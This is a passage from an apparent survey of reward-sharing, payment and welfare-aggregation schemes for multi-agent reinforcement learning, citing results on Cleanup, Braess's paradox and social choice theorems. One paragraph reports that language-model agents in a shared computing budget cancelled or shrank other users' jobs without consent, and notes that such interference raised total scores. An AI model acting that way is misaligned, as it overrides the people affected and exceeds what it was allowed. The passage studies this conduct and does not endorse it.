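In the schemes described so far, a payment directly changes the reward that an agent learns from. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent a balance of virtual money, which counts as part of the state. The money is valuable to an agent only because it can buy help later, so the scheme is designed to create an incentive to reach certain states.

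In one test, two agents take turns over 20 steps. On its turn, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to give the other 100. Two selfish Q-learners never helped each other and earned 0. When each started with one unit of money and could pay it for the other's help, they helped on every turn and earned 990 each.

The result is weaker than it looks because the contract obliges an agent to help once it is paid. The agents only had to learn to make offers, and each offer brought 100 in reward with no direct penalty. A better test would let agents reject the offer, or accept the payment and then refuse to help.

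### Are payments for every state worth the trouble?

Willis and colleagues object that contracts of this kind are burdensome to specify. An agent has to decide how much reward it would transfer for every combination of actions in every state, and any cost of writing a contract may recur at each step. Seven agents with eight actions each have about 2.1 million combinations in a single state, whereas a mixing matrix for seven agents has 49 entries. They prefer a single agreement, made before the game starts, to exchange fixed proportions of all future rewards.

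The experiments partly address this objection. Christoffersen and colleagues needed only one number per contract, but had to know in advance that cleaning deserved a payment and eating isolated apples deserved a fine. They acknowledge that the cause of the problem may be less obvious in other settings. Ivanov and colleagues avoid both the full list and the hand-written rule because their principal recommends one action to each agent and calculates the payments after the agents have acted. But the principal needs access to the agents' value estimates during training.

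Enforcing a state-dependent contract also requires someone to verify which agent cleaned the river or ate the wrong apple, while fixed proportions require only a record of what each agent earned. Fixed proportions also give agents no reason to wait for a better share. But they apply to all rewards, including those unrelated to the dilemma. Willis and colleagues later estimated that each agent in seven-agent Cleanup has to give away more than 70% of everything it earns. A cleaning contract, by contrast, transfers reward only when an agent removes waste.

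## Which group goals each scheme can serve

To make a group of agents act on human values, a designer has to choose both a global objective and the reward mixture that each agent learns from. The objective scores what the group achieves, and the mixture has to lead the agents to outcomes with a high score. Either choice can go wrong even if the other is sound. The agents may learn to pursue a badly chosen objective, or no available mixture may make them pursue a good one.

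### Harmless goals and poor results

A group can do badly even if every member has a reasonable goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with language-model agents that work for different people but draw on the same resources. They compared teams of separate agents, one per user, to a single coordinator agent that serves everyone.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs, and each researcher's agent knows only how important that researcher's jobs are. In another, four programmers each want a code change merged before a deadline, but there isn't time to merge them all. In a third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine appointments to fit them in. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models, in teams whose members could message each other.

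| Setting | Score | Model | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes | Share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
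| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

Only some of these losses come from the agents' goals. In a fourth setting, agents place a joint order or booking for a group, and one user has a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request but often had not yet read it, a problem that no mixture of rewards would fix. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

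The programmers' problem is closer to lacking a global objective. Teams put the more valuable of two changes first in only 19% to 49% of cases. Once the researchers told the agents the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams did about as well as the best arrangement with a team leader, which reached 97%. Sonnet 5 teams also needed an instruction to drop the last change. These agents followed instructions rather than learning from mixed rewards, so the experiment shows that a common objective helps but not which mixture of rewards would produce one.

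In the computing setting, agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, so a designer who measures only the total value of completed work would encourage it.

### Objectives other than total reward

Kwon and colleagues used D3C to learn the mixing matrix on the road network with Braess's paradox. They trained ten times on each of four goals: total commute time, inequality of commute times (how far each driver's time is from the average, summed over all drivers), the sum of these two, and carbon emissions. For emissions, they assumed one tree on each of the two original routes and two on the route with the shortcut. A route's emissions are its number of cars minus its number of trees, with a minimum of zero.

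The goals favour different traffic patterns:

| Routes of the four drivers | Average time | Inequality | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on each original route | 65 minutes | 0 | 2 |
| All on the shortcut | 80 minutes | 0 | 2 |
| One on each original route, two on the shortcut | 67.5 minutes | 30 | 0 |

Equality alone is a poor goal because it is fully met when all drivers are stuck in the same traffic jam. Under the emissions goal, the average trip is two and a half minutes longer, and two drivers travel 15 minutes longer than the other two. Kwon and colleagues found that D3C reduced inequality and emissions but lengthened commutes.

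On three of the four goals, the agents trained on that goal did best. The exception was commute time, which was lower when the agents trained on commute time plus inequality. Both goals have the same optimum, with two drivers on each original route, so the inequality term must have made that outcome easier to learn. Kwon and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser, a term that steadies learning.

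They found something similar in seven-agent Cleanup, with three training runs per goal. The combined goal was

Σ_i r_i − Σ_i |r_i − r̄|

where r̄ is the average reward. Agents trained on it collected about as much as agents trained on the team reward and shared it much more equally. When D3C trained on the total alone or on equality alone, the agents were about as equal as selfish learners but harvested few apples. Adding equality therefore helped with the total as well.

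However, if more than half of the agents are below average, the score falls whenever an agent above the average earns more. Suppose one agent eats seven apples and the other six eat none. The total is 7 and the distances from the average add up to 12, so the score is −5, lower than the 0 for a group that eats nothing. Halving the weight on inequality would prevent this, because one agent's gain would then always raise the score.

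Kwon and colleagues also tested the trained agents with unfamiliar bots. Some always cleaned, some never did, some took turns, and some cleaned only if others did. Agents trained on the combined goal earned the highest average reward across these scenarios. They did slightly better than agents trained directly on the scenarios, although that training may not have found the best policy. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the combined goal taught the agents to take turns, which suits many kinds of partner. The result is promising but preliminary, since it comes from only three runs in one game.

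In all of these experiments, the agents learned from weighted sums. The non-linear goal only determined which changes to the matrix D3C kept. A non-linear objective and a non-linear mixture are therefore separate choices, and researchers have tried all four combinations:

| Objective | Linear mixture | Non-linear mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Reward exchange, the original D3C | Reward networks that evolved to raise the group's total |
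| Non-linear | D3C trained on total reward plus equality | Agents that each maximise a sum of logarithms |

### Two theorems in favour of weighted sums

The best-known argument for making the global objective itself a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) gives its two assumptions. First, each individual and the group rank gambles by expected utility, which means they score every possible outcome and average the scores. Second, if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

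To see why other functions fail, take the product of two agents' returns and assume that the returns measure what each agent's owner wants. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

- The first gives the agents (2, 2) or (0, 0).
- The second gives them (2, 0) or (0, 2).

Each agent expects a return of 1 from either gamble, so both are indifferent between them. But if the designer averages the product over the outcomes, the first gamble scores 2 and the second scores 0, which violates the second assumption. If the designer multiplies the expected returns instead, both gambles score 1. But the outcomes (2, 0) and (0, 2) are each worth 0 when they are certain, and expected utility doesn't allow a coin toss between two outcomes worth 0 to be worth 1. The two ways of applying a curved function, expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns, therefore each break one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

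Harsanyi's theorem concerns the group's objective, not the mixture of rewards each agent learns from. An owner could accept the plain sum of rewards as the group's goal and still find that the agents achieve the highest sum when the mixture uses unequal weights, as they did in Cleanup.

The second theorem, which Kevin Roberts proved in 1979, is about incentives. A planner chooses among at least three options, asks people how much each option is worth to them and can pay or charge them money. The planner wants honesty to be everyone's best policy whatever the others report. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the result: if people's values can be any numbers and every option wins in at least one case, the planner must choose the option a with the highest value of

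Σ_i λ_i v_i(a) − κ(a)

Here v_i(a) is person i's value for option a, λ_i is a fixed non-negative weight, and κ(a) is a fixed handicap for option a.

A planner who wants to help the worst-off person faces a difficulty even with only two options. Suppose two robot owners need a charging station at either site A or site B. Owner 2 values site A at 2 and site B at 4.

| Owner 1's values for A and B | Lowest value at A | Lowest value at B | Planner's choice | Condition for owner 1 to be honest |
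|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 1 | A | B pays at most 2 more than A |
| 14 and 11 | 2 | 4 | B | B pays at least 3 more than A |

For a given report from owner 2, the payment to owner 1 can depend only on the chosen site. Otherwise owner 1 would give whichever report pays most for that site. No payments meet both conditions, so in one of the two cases owner 1 gains by lying.

Kwon and colleagues cite Roberts' theorem as a strong negative result, yet their own agents reached goals that are not weighted sums. The two are consistent because the designer of a simulation knows every agent's reward and doesn't have to ask. The theorem becomes relevant when agents have different owners who could misreport their rewards, though even then it has limits. Mishra and Sen describe a rule for values between 0 and 1 that makes honest reporting the best strategy without maximising a weighted sum. But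 they also prove that only weighted sums remain if each person's values lie in a range of this kind and the planner must treat all options symmetrically.

### Fair chances and the worst off

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's first assumption. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates the objection with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally. Many people think a fair lottery is better than giving the kidney directly to one of them. A sum of utilities can't express this, because exactly one patient gets the kidney either way.

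Epstein and Segal replace Harsanyi's assumption about the group with two others. The first follows from expected utility: if the group is indifferent between two options, it is also indifferent between a 70:30 lottery over them and a 30:70 lottery. The second contradicts expected utility: if the group is indifferent between two options that favour different people, it prefers a fair coin toss to either option. Together with standard conditions, these assumptions imply a quadratic welfare function of the expected utilities. One example for two people is

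W = A(u_1² + u_2²) + 2u_1u_2

with A between 0 and 1. If A is 0.5, giving the kidney to one patient scores 0.5, and the lottery, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5, scores 0.75. If A is 1, W is the square of the sum and both options score 1.

Harsanyi denied that lotteries make a decision fairer. He added that even if they did, artificial ones would be unnecessary, because accidents of birth and life history already distribute luck at random. Epstein and Segal reject the first claim but partly accept the second. They argue that a lottery may not make the group better off if natural chance has already served as one.

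If a group prefers coin tosses, its weights must depend on past lotteries. Otherwise, once the first patient has won the toss, the same reasoning seems to call for another toss, and so on forever, so the group never decides. Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss changes the situation, because the loser has already had a fair chance.

They give an example with one treatment that can't be divided and two units of money. The treatment is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. If the group maximises the product of expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the treatment and give each person one unit of money. Suppose person 1 wins. Keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24, but giving both units of money to person 2 gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30. The group would break its promise.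 To keep it, the group has to switch after the toss to

u_1u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2

which is 172 for the original plan and 156 for the alternative. The extra terms reflect what each person would have received if the coin had landed the other way.

When agents learn to maximise a curved function of expected returns, an agent can undo a fair plan if it recalculates its goal mid-episode and ignores what has already happened. Following the learned policy for the whole episode avoids this.

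Others defend summing by changing what is summed. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting fair treatment as part of each outcome, so that losing a fair lottery is better than being passed over. Bradley and Stefánsson accept part of this reply but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes. They prefer a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake. If each of two patients values a 50% chance of a kidney at 0.6 of a kidney, the lottery is worth 1.2 in total, more than the 1 from giving the kidney to either patient outright. For learning agents, both approaches amount to adding a reward for fair procedure, which someone then has to measure.

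Another objection is that a sum ignores how utility is divided. Epstein and Segal credit this point to the economist Amartya Sen and note that their quadratic function addresses it, because the function rises with average utility and falls with the variance. The objection is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where rewards are often not utilities. If a robot earns money and each extra dollar matters less to its owner, the owner's utility may be closer to the logarithm of the robot's return. Adding these logarithms at the end of each episode then gives the kind of sum that Harsanyi recommends. A sum of logarithms can therefore express either a special concern for the poor or just an accurate measure of what people want.

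### Owners who make different predictions

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights can fail when people's probabilities differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

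If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27 by their own prediction. Both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If the weight on Alice is between one third and two thirds, splitting the cake is best whatever its colour. Above that range Alice always gets the whole cake, and below it Bob does. Even if the robot breaks ties by colour at the boundaries, at least one of them expects less than 27.

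Critch and Russell prove that if a policy cannot be improved for one owner without hurting the other, it must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has observed. It must also judge what is good for each owner by that owner's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and gave a red cake probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, seeing a red cake changes their weights to 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. If their predictions are the same, the ratio never changes, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell also built a simple learning agent of this kind and observed it settling such bets.

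The gain exists only in the owners' expectations. Alice and Bob together expect 54 from the bet, but it always yields 30, while splitting the cake yields 40, the most they can get. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) raises the related objection that the result is bad for the group when the agent has better information than its owners. Sharing that information might serve the owners better than letting them bet. Critch and Russell assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

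The theorem covers a single agent that follows a policy agreed in advance. Among separate learners, a rule that shifts weight according to observations could create the same problem as other state-dependent weights. If Alice's robot could influence which cake arrives, it would have a reason to look for red ones.

### Owners with different degrees of patience

Pitis's own argument concerns discount factors. An agent has two objectives, work and play, and can do one of them per day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Adding up the two discounted values gives:

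| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. The same thing can happen to a household robot whose two owners differ in patience.

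Pitis proves that no reward based only on the current state and action can always combine such objectives consistently. The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.7. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

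For reward mixing, this means that the weights depend on time. If a learner uses a single discount factor γ, it can represent an owner with discount factor γ_i by giving that owner's reward a weight of (γ_i/γ)^t at step t, because

γ^t · (γ_i/γ)^t · r_i = γ_i^t · r_i

The learner then needs the step number as part of its state. In the more general case, where discount factors vary with states and actions, it needs one extra number per objective.

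The drawback of consistency is that the first day's preferences control every later day. Pitis suggests a compromise in which current weights gradually replace the old ones. In one example, the agent slowly comes to value an occasional day off. If it keeps its original weights, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences. If it blends in 10% of the current weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.105 by the same preferences, only slightly less.

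### Matching goals to schemes

The table shows which schemes suit which goals and how good the evidence is.

| Goal | Suitable scheme | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | Linear mixing with tuned or learned weights | Measured in many games |
| Equal returns | Sum of logarithms, or linear mixing trained on total reward plus equality | Measured in Cleanup, with few training runs |
| Best result for the worst-off agent | Minimum or generalized Gini function of the returns | Mostly argued for groups, measured for single controllers |
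| Equal chances at something indivisible | Concave function of the expected returns | Argued |
| Duties that hold only in some states | Payments for particular actions in those states | Measured by their effect on total reward |
| Duties that hold only in some states | State-dependent mixing weights | Argued |
| Serving owners with different beliefs | Weights that follow each owner's predictions | Proved for one agent, with a small demonstration |
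| Serving owners with different patience | Weights that change over time | Proved for one agent |

**Efficiency.** Linear mixing is the natural first choice if the designer cares only about total reward. State-dependent weights are worth trying when different agents need the most help at different times in an episode, as in LToS's traffic grid.

**Equality.** The logarithm is simpler to use than a learned matrix because it adjusts the weights without a search, but it needs positive returns and a sensible zero point. Xu and colleagues again found a gain in equality from the logarithm in their second set of experiments. D3C with an equality term doesn't have the logarithm's requirements, but its agents must learn the matrix while they learn to act.

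The minimum exactly expresses the goal of helping the **worst-off** agent, but it can leave a group with nothing to learn from. If one robot is broken and earns 0 whatever the others do, every policy has a minimum of 0. The generalized Gini function still gives some weight to the other agents. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's mediator raised the lowest return in small games, but mostly in those where a fair outcome also had the highest total return.

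**Conditional duties.** Christoffersen and colleagues' fine for eating isolated apples in Harvest enforces a conditional duty, but the researchers had to specify it in advance. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, start from a separate ethical objective. They first compute an equilibrium in which the agents behave ethically, and then a weight that combines the ethical objective with the agents' own goals, so that the agents learn to behave ethically while pursuing those goals. They illustrate the method with an apple-gathering game. The weight is constant, so any conditions on the duty have to be part of the ethical reward.

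Many conditional duties don't need state-dependent weights. Suppose cars should make way for ambulances. If each car puts a fixed weight on the ambulance's travel time, the weight affects the car's behaviour only when the car could be in the way. State-dependent weights become useful if cars should make way only when the ambulance is carrying a patient, since a car can delay an empty ambulance just as much. Even then, the designer could keep the weights fixed and change the ambulance's reward to count only the minutes with a patient on board.

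Reward sharing can protect a pedestrian who has no agent in the system only if some agent's reward already reflects the pedestrian's safety. Otherwise, there is no such reward to share, and the designer has to add one.
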